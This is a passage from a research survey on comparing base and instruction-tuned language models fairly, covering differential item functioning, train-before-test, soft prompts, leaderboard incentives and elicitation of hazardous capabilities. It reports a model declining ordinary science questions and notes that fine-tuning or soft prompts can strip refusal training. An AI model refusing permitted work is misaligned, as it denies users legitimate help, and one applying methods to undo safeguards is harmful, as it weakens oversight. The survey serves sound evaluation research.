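Defenders of the requirement can reply that without a test, researchers have no grounds for assuming the bias is small. Survey researchers have had a similar argument. In 2021, Welzel and colleagues called non-invariance an overstated problem, and Meuleman and colleagues responded by defending invariance testing in research that compares countries.

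Zheng and Yang found that choosing items by their differential item functioning (DIF) barely affected the order of models that were far apart, so exact invariance was not necessary for ranking them. But choosing items this way reversed 31% to 47% of near ties in four benchmarks, so the order of those pairs depended on which items were in the test. This suggests estimating the bias and comparing it with the gap between the models, rather than treating invariance as pass or fail. The estimate has to include any effect that applies to every item.

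### The missing comparison of base and tuned models

*SkillEval* (2026) is the closest work to a DIF study of instruction tuning. It used answers to several benchmarks to estimate how well models had mastered particular skills, and compared 81 base models with their own tuned versions. On average, the tuned models' estimated mastery was more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. Most of the clearer gains were in following instructions.

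The prompt format can raise or lower an estimate of mastery, so this near balance may not mean that tuning adds little beyond the ability to follow instructions. If a format hampered base models on reasoning questions, for example, the method would underestimate their reasoning.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) looks for exam questions that work differently for chatbots and human learners. *LLMs as Math Examinees*, a conference abstract, announces a differential item functioning analysis of 300 models on TIMSS, an international mathematics test, but gives no results and does not name the groups it compares.

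A realistic number of models would be enough for a study of base and tuned models. In the worked example of the Mantel-Haenszel test, 60 models per group gave a standard error of about 1.0. The standard error would be about 0.85 with 81 pairs and about 0.7 with 120 pairs, the number that Shapira and colleagues tested in both plain text and chat. With 120 pairs, an item would need an MH D-DIF of about 2.2 to count as large, compared with 2.6 in the worked example, before any allowance for shared parents.

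## Giving every model the same training before the test

A prompt format can lower the scores of one group of models on every question, and neither DIF analysis nor averaging over prompts reliably corrects this. Evaluators can instead train every model on the same examples of the task and then test them all in one format, so that no model has had much more training on the task than another.

### Training on the test task

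*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies how much training on the test task affects comparisons of models. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might mix question-and-answer templates into the pretraining text, or choose the pretraining data that gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, because the model need not see any test questions. The researchers consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

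They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and the mathematics problems of GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt. They then fitted a regression to separate the effect of a model's age from that of the computation spent on pretraining it:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the pretraining computation (about 6 × parameters × training tokens) and *c* is the point on the log scale below which models only guess. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The researchers chose that date because developers began in late 2023 to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining in their technical reports. Moving the date by two months in either direction gave similar results.

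The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both leads were statistically significant. The five worked examples evidently did not make up for the difference in the models' earlier training.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for three passes. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, the newer models no longer had a significant lead on either test. The older models had improved far more, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than 10 points.

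In a second, more flexible regression, the newer models' remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU result makes a lead of more than about 1.5 points unlikely, but the GSM8K result is consistent with a lead or a deficit of 6 points.

Equal training also reordered the models. The average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21.

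### Creating the gap on purpose

A model's release date is only a rough guide to its training history, and newer models could differ from older ones in other ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with only the older models, fine-tuning copies of them on the task data and keeping the originals as a control group. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. When the researchers trained both groups on the task data, the difference was small and no longer significant.

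The experiment shows that task training can produce a gap of the observed size and that more of the same training can remove it. It can't prove that the newer models' lead arose this way, but a further check supports that explanation. A classifier given only a model's pretraining computation and GSM8K score distinguished older models from newer ones with 73.9% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned the older models, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With MMLU scores instead, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 52.2%.

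### Rewriting cloze tests as multiple choice

The same study gives direct evidence that the effect of format depends on a model's training history. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag with the cloze method. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones with the same pretraining computation. The researchers then gave the same models the same questions in MMLU's format, listing the options in the prompt and having the models pick a letter. The newer models now led by a margin similar to their lead on MMLU.

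| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | No significant lead | Large lead | No significant lead |
| HellaSwag | No significant lead | Large lead | No significant lead |
| MMLU | No significant lead | 7.3 points | No significant lead |

The gap between the models grows by roughly 7 points from one format to the other, which is a model-by-format interaction. Contamination is an unlikely cause, because a model that had memorised the ARC answers should have had an advantage in cloze format too.

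For the MMLU row, the researchers changed the test instead of training the models. Switching from letters to cloze removed the newer models' lead. The researchers conclude that these models score higher largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more. An evaluator who only wants to compare knowledge could therefore use cloze scoring and skip the training, at least on tests with short fixed answers.

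For ARC and HellaSwag, the researchers trained the models on the same multiple-choice questions they had used for MMLU. This closed the gap on both tests, so the training has to resemble the task but doesn't need to cover the same material.

### Sixty-one models and 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether giving every model the same training would also make different benchmarks agree about which models are better. They used 61 base and instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models.

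Average agreement between pairs of benchmarks, measured with Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after training. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Training also brought the rankings of base and tuned versions of the same model closer together. Before training, the base version of Gemma-2-9B ranked first on NQ-Open, where models write short factual answers, and its tuned version ranked 17th. After training, they ranked first and second. The two versions of Qwen2.5-14B moved from second and 24th to third and fourth.

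Worked examples in the prompt are a cheaper form of preparation, but they helped less. For the five benchmarks that agreed least with the rest, the average τ with the other benchmarks was as follows:

| Benchmark | No examples | Five examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
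| QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer?) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Benchmarks could agree on a wrong ranking if fine-tuning imposed an order of its own, for instance by favouring models that learn quickly from small datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested this by ranking the base models on how well they predicted recent web text before any fine-tuning. That ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the order seems to reflect something the base models already had. For tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

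The selection of benchmarks may have raised the agreement somewhat, because the researchers dropped cases in which the method might have worked badly. They excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training. They also excluded a sixth because its ranking of the models ran opposite to almost all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt.

LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* describes a public leaderboard that ranks models after they have all had the same training. The leaderboard is meant for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data.

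### Preparing a model without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer and earns a reward for getting it right. This mainly teaches the form of the task.
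2. The model answers each test question 32 times without access to the correct answer. The most common answer counts as correct, and responses that match it earn the reward.

The rank correlation between two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 with this preparation. Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could give models an unfair advantage. To check for this, the researchers trained several models on half the questions of another mathematics test, MATH500. The models scored almost the same on that half as on the other half.

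The method nearly closed some large gaps between models and their descendants. Developers had reported that various versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had trained further for reasoning, beat the original by 27 points on average. After both stages the average gap almost vanished. The study gives exact figures for a smaller Llama model and Oat-Zero-3B, a version trained with reinforcement learning:

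| | MATH500, as reported | MATH500, after preparation | OlympiadBench, as reported | OlympiadBench, after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The starting model could almost certainly solve more than 1% of the problems, since one worked question and its own majority votes brought it to 40%. But the "as reported" scores come from other researchers' papers, which used their own prompts and length limits. These differences may be why Oat-Zero's scores fell, and they could also explain some of the change in the gap.

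Wang and Heckel interpret the results to mean that much of the reported progress in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the second stage is itself reasoning training, similar to what some of the descendants had received, so the starting models may instead have acquired the skill during preparation. Models distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their lead, which suggests that the method does not simply make all models equal.

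The first stage is essential on unfamiliar tasks. Without it, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a clinical diagnosis test, because unanimous answers earn the reward whether or not they are right. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming tasks, where two correct programs can look different. On GSM8K, preparing and testing one small model took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

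### Soft-prompt tuning

Soft-prompt tuning is a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The evaluator puts a few extra vectors in front of the question and adjusts only those until the model gives the desired answers on training examples. These vectors work like an instruction but need not correspond to any words.

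Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, used ten vectors and about 640 training examples per benchmark. The vectors amount to roughly 0.0006% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. In a blog post about the study, Erkan writes that tuning takes about a minute and a half for a model of that size.

The study scored format and knowledge separately. A model got the format right if its answer had the required form, and the knowledge right if its answer was correct in any form. During tuning, format scores rose to between 90% and 100% while knowledge scores stayed flat. This suggests that the tuning taught the models how to answer without teaching them the subject, which is what an evaluator wants.

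In one of Erkan's examples, a base model correctly works out that a girl has 16 seashells, but it never writes the answer after the four hash signs that the marking software searches for. Instead, it repeats the question and gives wrong answers. After tuning, the model writes the answer in the right place and stops.

Erkan and colleagues also found that base models' scores with soft prompts predicted the ranking of their fully trained versions better than zero-shot or few-shot scores did. However, the comparison covered only seven models, and many of the base models' scores with ordinary prompts were too close to zero to distinguish the models well, which made them a very weak baseline.

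### What leaderboards reward

Developers have a reason to prepare their models for a test if a higher rank brings them customers or attention. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company tried 27 private versions there before it released a model that ranked second.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this competition as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed underlying capability and decides how much extra training for the benchmark to give it. The developer's payoff is

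payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the extra training

The analysis assumes that the more capable of two models scores higher if both get the same amount of benchmark training, and that extra training brings smaller and smaller gains. It also assumes that catching up with a stronger model does not get easier as the target score rises.

A game is in equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The researchers prove that in any equilibrium of this game nobody does extra training. The developer in last place gains nothing from extra training and stops, so the developer above needs none to stay ahead, and so on up the table. The ranking then follows capability. But this holds only if, for every model below the top,

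cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

If overtaking another model takes little enough extra training at any point in the ranking, the game has no equilibrium, so developers always have a reason to change how much they train.

Train-before-test means a model needs much more extra training to overtake another, because every model has already made the easy gains. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models on WinoGrande, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After the evaluator had trained every model for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed 384,668 more to change it. The second figure comes from fitted curves, so its rough size is more informative than the exact number.

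The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the more capable model always scores higher after equal training. Chen and colleagues checked this assumption within one family of models, using size as a stand-in for capability. It is most likely to fail when the models come from different families and have different training histories.

### How to run the comparison

The following procedure draws on these studies:

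1. Choose training examples that match the test's form, including the number of options and the way a model has to give its answer. Remove any test questions from them. If the aim is to compare existing knowledge, avoid examples that teach the subject.
2. Set aside separate validation questions for choosing settings. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50,000 training, 1,000 validation and 10,000 test questions per benchmark.
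3. Give every model the same examples and the same number of passes through them. Try the same list of learning rates for each model and keep the one that gives the best validation score. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the model.
4. Train and test each tuned model both with and without its chat template, and keep the version with the better validation score.
5. Test all the models at several points during training, including before it starts. Continue until the gaps between them stop changing by more than the margin of error.
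6. Repeat the training with a second dataset and check that the ranking holds.
7. Report the scores before and after training.

Because of step 4, the format may still differ between models after equal training. An evaluator who wants exactly the same format for every model has to skip that step and accept that some tuned models may do worse.

Step 5 answers the question of how much training is enough. Take the base and tuned models from the earlier invented example, which scored 48% and 70% in chat format, and suppose that both now train on the same questions:

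| Training examples | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 70 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 72 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 69 | 74 | 5 |
| 16,000 | 71 | 75 | 4 |
| 64,000 | 72 | 76 | 4 |

An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 examples would report a gap more than twice as large as the final one. From 16,000 examples onward, the gap is stable, although both scores are still rising slightly.

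The final gap has three parts:

gap after training = gap in original ability + gap in what the training taught + remaining gap in fit

Enough training should bring the last term close to zero. The middle term is harder to rule out. The base model gained 24 points and the tuned model 6, and some of those gains may come from new knowledge. Scoring knowledge and format separately, as in the soft-prompt study, helps to tell them apart, as does testing the trained models on related questions the training data did not cover.

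The GSM8K result above has this weakness. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably taught the older models some mathematics, so their equal scores afterwards don't show that they were equally good at it before. The MMLU result is easier to interpret. Wang and Heckel point out that its training questions are mostly about reading comprehension, whereas the test covers general knowledge, so the older models can't have learned many of the answers from them.

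### Equal data and unequal benefit

Training that helps one model can damage another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard learning rate reduced accuracy for the Qwen 2 models and four others with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they had to cut the rate to a tenth for these models. All of them were from the newer group, so identical settings would have lowered only the newer models' scores and might have led an evaluator to conclude that the older ones were better. Treating models equally has to mean searching equally hard for good settings for each one, just as it does with prompts. In a check on MMLU, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' settings alone. The newer models' lead changed only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

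Training also equalises models only as far as it resembles the test. The researchers tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead shrank on all five but remained significant on two, MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems from MATH. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four, so the models had little practice with the letters from E onward. When the researchers cut each MMLU-Pro question to four options, the lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

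The choice of training data can affect scores a good deal. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, changing the single worked question moved the score by less than 1 point. They used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of data would change the ranking of several models. The ranking could change if one collection resembles a particular model's earlier training, so the choice of collection can favour one developer, as the choice of prompt can.

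Computing time and access also limit the method. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, while running the tests took about 400. Fine-tuning and soft prompts both require a level of access to models that many companies do not provide. The strongest models are often closed, so evaluators may have to leave them out or compare them by prompting alone.

Even a well-run comparison measures how models perform after further training, which can differ from how they perform as released. On the clinical diagnosis test, MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, scored 69.4% as released and 86% after the two-stage preparation. A hospital that installs the released model gets the lower-scoring version. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores after training alongside ordinary scores.

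### Capability and propensity

Train-before-test suits claims about capability, meaning what a model can do or could readily learn to do. A correct answer to a chemistry question is correct however the evaluator elicited it, and a model that still fails after good preparation has been tested fairly. The method is especially relevant when users can fine-tune a model themselves, as with open weights, because the developer has then released what the model could learn as well as what it can already do. The medical study by Jeong and colleagues compared fine-tuned models for this purpose, and evaluators can take the same approach when testing for dangerous capabilities.

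Propensity is how readily a model behaves in some way, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user. Training the models before a propensity test can change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and model B refuses 40%. An evaluator trains both on 5,000 conversations in which the assistant always answers, and afterwards both refuse 5%. This result is poor evidence of how the released models behave, because the evaluator taught them to comply. Training on refusals would have made both look cautious. Unlike a capability test, a propensity test has no correct answers for the training to aim for, so any choice of examples pushes the models towards some behaviour.

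Neutral examples do not fully solve the problem, because even a training set of harmless trivia questions rewards a model for always giving an answer, which could make it less likely to refuse. Lighter methods, such as soft prompts, carry the same risk. *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* reports that optimising a soft prompt to predict ordinary web text reversed the chat training of the chat version of TinyLlama, a small open model, without changing its weights. A soft prompt meant only to fix the format of a base model's answers could likewise weaken a tuned model's trained behaviour.

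Evaluators who compare propensities therefore usually have to change the prompt rather than the models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives base and tuned models the same unfinished sentences and warns against a format that confounds a model's type with its disposition. It assumes that tuned models complete sentences as well as base models do. This needs testing for each set of prompts, since the tuned models in the false-belief study by Trott and colleagues did slightly better with their own templates.

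Evaluators can still use training to measure how easily someone could change a model's propensities. For refusals, they can fine-tune two models on the same harmful examples and record how many it takes before each model stops refusing. This measure of resistance to tampering matters for open models, but it doesn't show how often either model refuses as released.

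## Adjusting comparisons of dangerous knowledge and capability

Tests of whether a model could help someone cause harm are capability tests, but underestimating a model's capability has very different consequences from overestimating it. A poorly suited prompt format makes a model look safer than it is, so its developer may release it without safeguards. A score that is too high leads to unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and hinder legitimate research.

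The difference in cost determines how much evidence of safety an evaluator needs. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, *L* is the loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and *C* is the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If the loss is 19 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards whenever *p* is above 5%. A failed test in one format rarely brings *p* that low. For evaluators, estimating each model's ceiling (the most it can do with good elicitation) is therefore usually more important than using identical prompts.

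A poor prompt format can skew comparisons between models with and without a safeguard, in either direction. If the format hides knowledge only in the safeguarded model, the safeguard looks better than it is. If it hides knowledge in both models, both score close to chance and a good safeguard looks useless.

### Models trained without hazardous text

Developers can remove text about dangerous topics from the training data so that a model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in how their training data was filtered. A strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8% to 9% of documents. A weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it kept any of these documents that a classifier labeled harmless.

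O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology with both helpful and harmful uses. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and do not ask for weapon designs. Many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models that saw only the options scored 50% to 55%. The researchers therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 of the original questions, leaving out those that make sense only with the options in view.

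| Model | All questions, letters | Guessable questions, letters | Remaining 868, letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models scored lower in every column, so the finding that filtering reduced their knowledge doesn't depend on the format, but the amount of knowledge that seems to remain does. On the 868 questions, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing, which scores 25%. In cloze format, neither filtered model was distinguishable from guessing. Format may not account for the whole contrast, because the two columns contain different questions and the cloze set includes many of the guessable ones.

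An evaluator who wants an upper bound would use the letter scores, but these may still include some guessing. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three larger models, answered 33.5% of the 868 questions correctly from the answer options alone. The filtered models scored barely higher when they were given the questions too. They are much smaller and may be worse at guessing, so the comparison does not prove that they know nothing. Testing them on the options alone would show how much of their score comes from guessing.

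Another experiment suggests that test scores depend on something besides knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more attentive to biological terms and so better at exploiting shortcuts.

Filtering could also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, which would lower scores even without a loss of knowledge. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models the same training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, a form of train-before-test. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format probably does not explain it.

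Format made more difference when O'Brien and colleagues compared models from different developers. Gemma-3 4B scored 9 points higher than their unfiltered model on the 868 questions answered by letter, but the two were level in cloze format. The base version of OLMo-2 7B scored 1.8 points higher than its instruction-tuned version with letters and 2.4 points lower in cloze format. Chance could explain a reversal that small, but an evaluator who saw results for only one format might have reported that tuning had added or removed hazardous knowledge.

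The format also affected which safeguard looked better. Circuit-breaking, which trains a model further to scramble its processing of chosen topics, did slightly better than filtering on the letter questions and slightly worse in cloze. The difference between the two was clearer after more training than under any prompt. Ordinary training on harmless text soon undid circuit-breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

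Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. A test without reference material therefore can't support a claim about a model with a search tool.

### Later tests of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out individual tokens. To prepare their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) for each kind of test, they trained them on multiple-choice questions for one and conversations for the other.

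Models trained with filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. When they wrote free responses to medical questions, token filtering made their answers about ten times less likely to be correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. A multiple-choice test cannot distinguish between two models that both score at chance, so it may miss knowledge that shows up when a model writes freely. The filtered models still handled ordinary requests well, so a general inability to write answers does not explain their medical results.

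Small models pose a similar problem, because their accuracy can stay near chance while their knowledge changes. For example, if the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 24% while a wrong option stays at 30%, the model has learned something but still picks the wrong option. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore scored the probability of the correct answer text. It also measured how much additional medical text each model had to train on before it could predict new medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

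A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.1 million tokens. A model that Glarou and Jaggi had also pushed away from medical text during pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. They looked for the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest on each model, so a poor setting was less likely to make a model look resistant.

But 0.1 million tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too short to teach much medicine. Much of the recovery probably came from learning the style and vocabulary of medical articles. This may be why filtering looks so much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had to answer questions. The two studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes, so their token counts are not directly comparable.

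Filtering pretraining data protects some kinds of model better than others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little further training could reverse the effects of filtering in models trained on protein sequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

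### Refusals that look like ignorance

An instruction-tuned model may refuse to give an answer it knows. If the marking software counts refusals as errors, the score reflects both the model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse. The problem is worse when only one model can refuse. In this invented example, an evaluator gives three models 1,000 questions on hazardous knowledge. The evaluator scores the base and domain-tuned models by the probabilities of the option letters, which always produces an answer, but has the instruction-tuned model write its answers, so it can refuse.

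| | Base | Domain-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 550 | 600 | 455 |
| Wrong | 450 | 400 | 245 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Score if refusals count as wrong | 55% | 60% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 55% | 60% | 65% |

The instruction-tuned model comes last if refusals count as wrong and first if they are left out. Neither figure measures its knowledge, because it could have answered anywhere from none to all of the refused questions correctly. Its true score therefore lies between 45.5% and 75.5%. Leaving out refusals assumes that the model would have done equally well on the refused questions, which is doubtful because the most hazardous questions may also be the most specialised. If a version of the model trained without refusals scored 62% overall and matched the original on the questions the original answered, it would have got 55% of the refused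 questions right.

In 2026, the commercial model Claude Fable 5 declined some ordinary science questions that its safeguards had flagged as biology or cybersecurity, including 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 filled in, but its standing dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. The article also describes one group that reported the tasks Fable 5 completed alone separately from those where Opus 4.8 helped. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for claims about the product's usefulness, but it underestimates what the model knows.

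Developers can prevent refusals from hiding a model's ability by testing a version that has not learned to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that refusals lowered the model's scores on several biological and chemical tests, so the company took some of the published scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic also used a helpful-only version to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself.

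A helpful-only model still gives an imperfect estimate of maximum capability. The one Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also came from an earlier point in training, and Anthropic thinks it may have been worse than the final model at judging the quality of its own scientific plans. Testing this version instead of the released model removes most refusals but introduces other differences in training history.

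The same system card shows how updating a test can change a ranking. Anthropic revised its software for a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 with the new software. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. All four scores were far above the human experts' average of 0.221, the company's threshold for a notable result, so the reversal did not affect the conclusion.

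### How testers organise elicitation

Elicitation involves more than removing refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute tries to find out what models can do with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or software that guides them through a task. It cites research in which such methods improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A difference in elicitation can therefore easily be larger than the difference between two models.

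The protocol requires a suitable baseline, a planned analysis and a pilot study before the main experiment. Researchers have to keep test material out of the data they use to develop prompts. They also look for gross failures, such as a model using a tool incorrectly, and share both the methods that worked and those that didn't. Some parts of elicitation still depend on skill and judgment, and AISI treats its advice on those parts as provisional.

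AISI also matches the effort to the people who might misuse a model, since they differ in expertise, technical skill and computing power. In tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Non-specialist scientists found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. The ceiling can be much higher for an expert team than for a novice, so a report should specify which users its estimate applies to.

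Evaluators of AI agents also have to decide which failures to repair. Spurious failures, such as when software cuts off the instructions, have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. Real failures, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators can repair spurious failures wherever they occur, but they should work on real ones only in practice tasks, because repairing them during the test would give the model answers it could not have found itself.

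The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Evaluators trying to measure the most a model can do therefore need to correct only spurious failures. Otherwise, they could keep helping until any model passed.

Nobody can prove that elicitation was good enough. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and defend this assumption and others, such as that the test tasks represent the real danger. They think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. A claim that a model "could not do the task" therefore needs a description of how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to do it.

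### A rule for comparing base, domain-tuned and instruction-tuned models

For claims about dangerous capability, the evaluator should give each model an equal chance to do its best and report how close the search came to running out of improvements:

1. Decide whose misuse the test should represent, and what tools, expertise and computing power those people have. If they could retrain the model, include training in the budget.
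2. Set the same budget for every model, including the number of prompts, attempts per question, room for reasoning and staff time.
3. Put plain-text and chat prompts on one list, with and without worked examples, and include one prompt that every model can use. Choose each model's format on validation questions and score it on separate test questions.
4. Count refusals separately. Use a version without refusals if one exists, and otherwise report the lowest and highest scores that the refusals allow.
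5. Report each score with an interval, and the result on the shared prompt beside it.
6. Report how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget.

The last step matters because equal effort may bring one model close to its best possible score and leave another far below its own. The invented results below are for the three models in the refusal example, with the version trained without refusals replacing the instruction-tuned one. Each figure is a model's score on fresh questions with the best prompt found so far.

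| Prompts tried | Base | Domain-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 57% | 61% |
| 20 | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| 40 | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Gain from last doubling | 5 points | 1 point | 0 points |

With 1,000 questions, each final score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The base model is behind after 40 prompts, but its score is still rising by 5 points each time the number of prompts doubles. The evaluator can report that the base model scored lowest after 40 prompts, but not that its best achievable score is lower than the other models'.

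A safety decision usually compares each model with a threshold as well as with other models. A cautious rule treats a model as below the threshold only if

score + margin of error + allowance for further elicitation < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 66% and the allowance assumes two more doublings with the same gain as the last. The domain-tuned model reaches 60 + 3 + 2 = 65, and the instruction-tuned model reaches 62 + 3 + 0 = 65, so both pass. The base model reaches 55 + 3 + 10 = 68, so the evaluator cannot clear it, even though its unadjusted score is the lowest.

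The allowance is a judgement, because gains may shrink sooner or continue for longer than expected. Even a flat score shows only that this kind of search has stopped helping. A new tool or further training could raise the score again, as happened with the circuit-broken models that had seemed to lack the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues only prompted them.

### Whether unequal prompts let evaluators choose the result

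One objection to letting evaluators give each model a different prompt is that they could produce whatever ranking they want. This danger is real, because in the medical comparisons by Jeong and colleagues, choosing the prompt to suit one model greatly increased its wins.

But the procedure above limits the evaluator's choice of prompt. Every model's list includes the shared prompt, and a search can replace it only with a prompt that scores at least as well on the validation questions. Apart from chance differences between the validation and test questions, a separate prompt therefore cannot make a model look less capable than the shared prompt would. A company that wants its model to look safe gains nothing by choosing a separate prompt, and would do better to insist on a shared prompt that suits its model badly.

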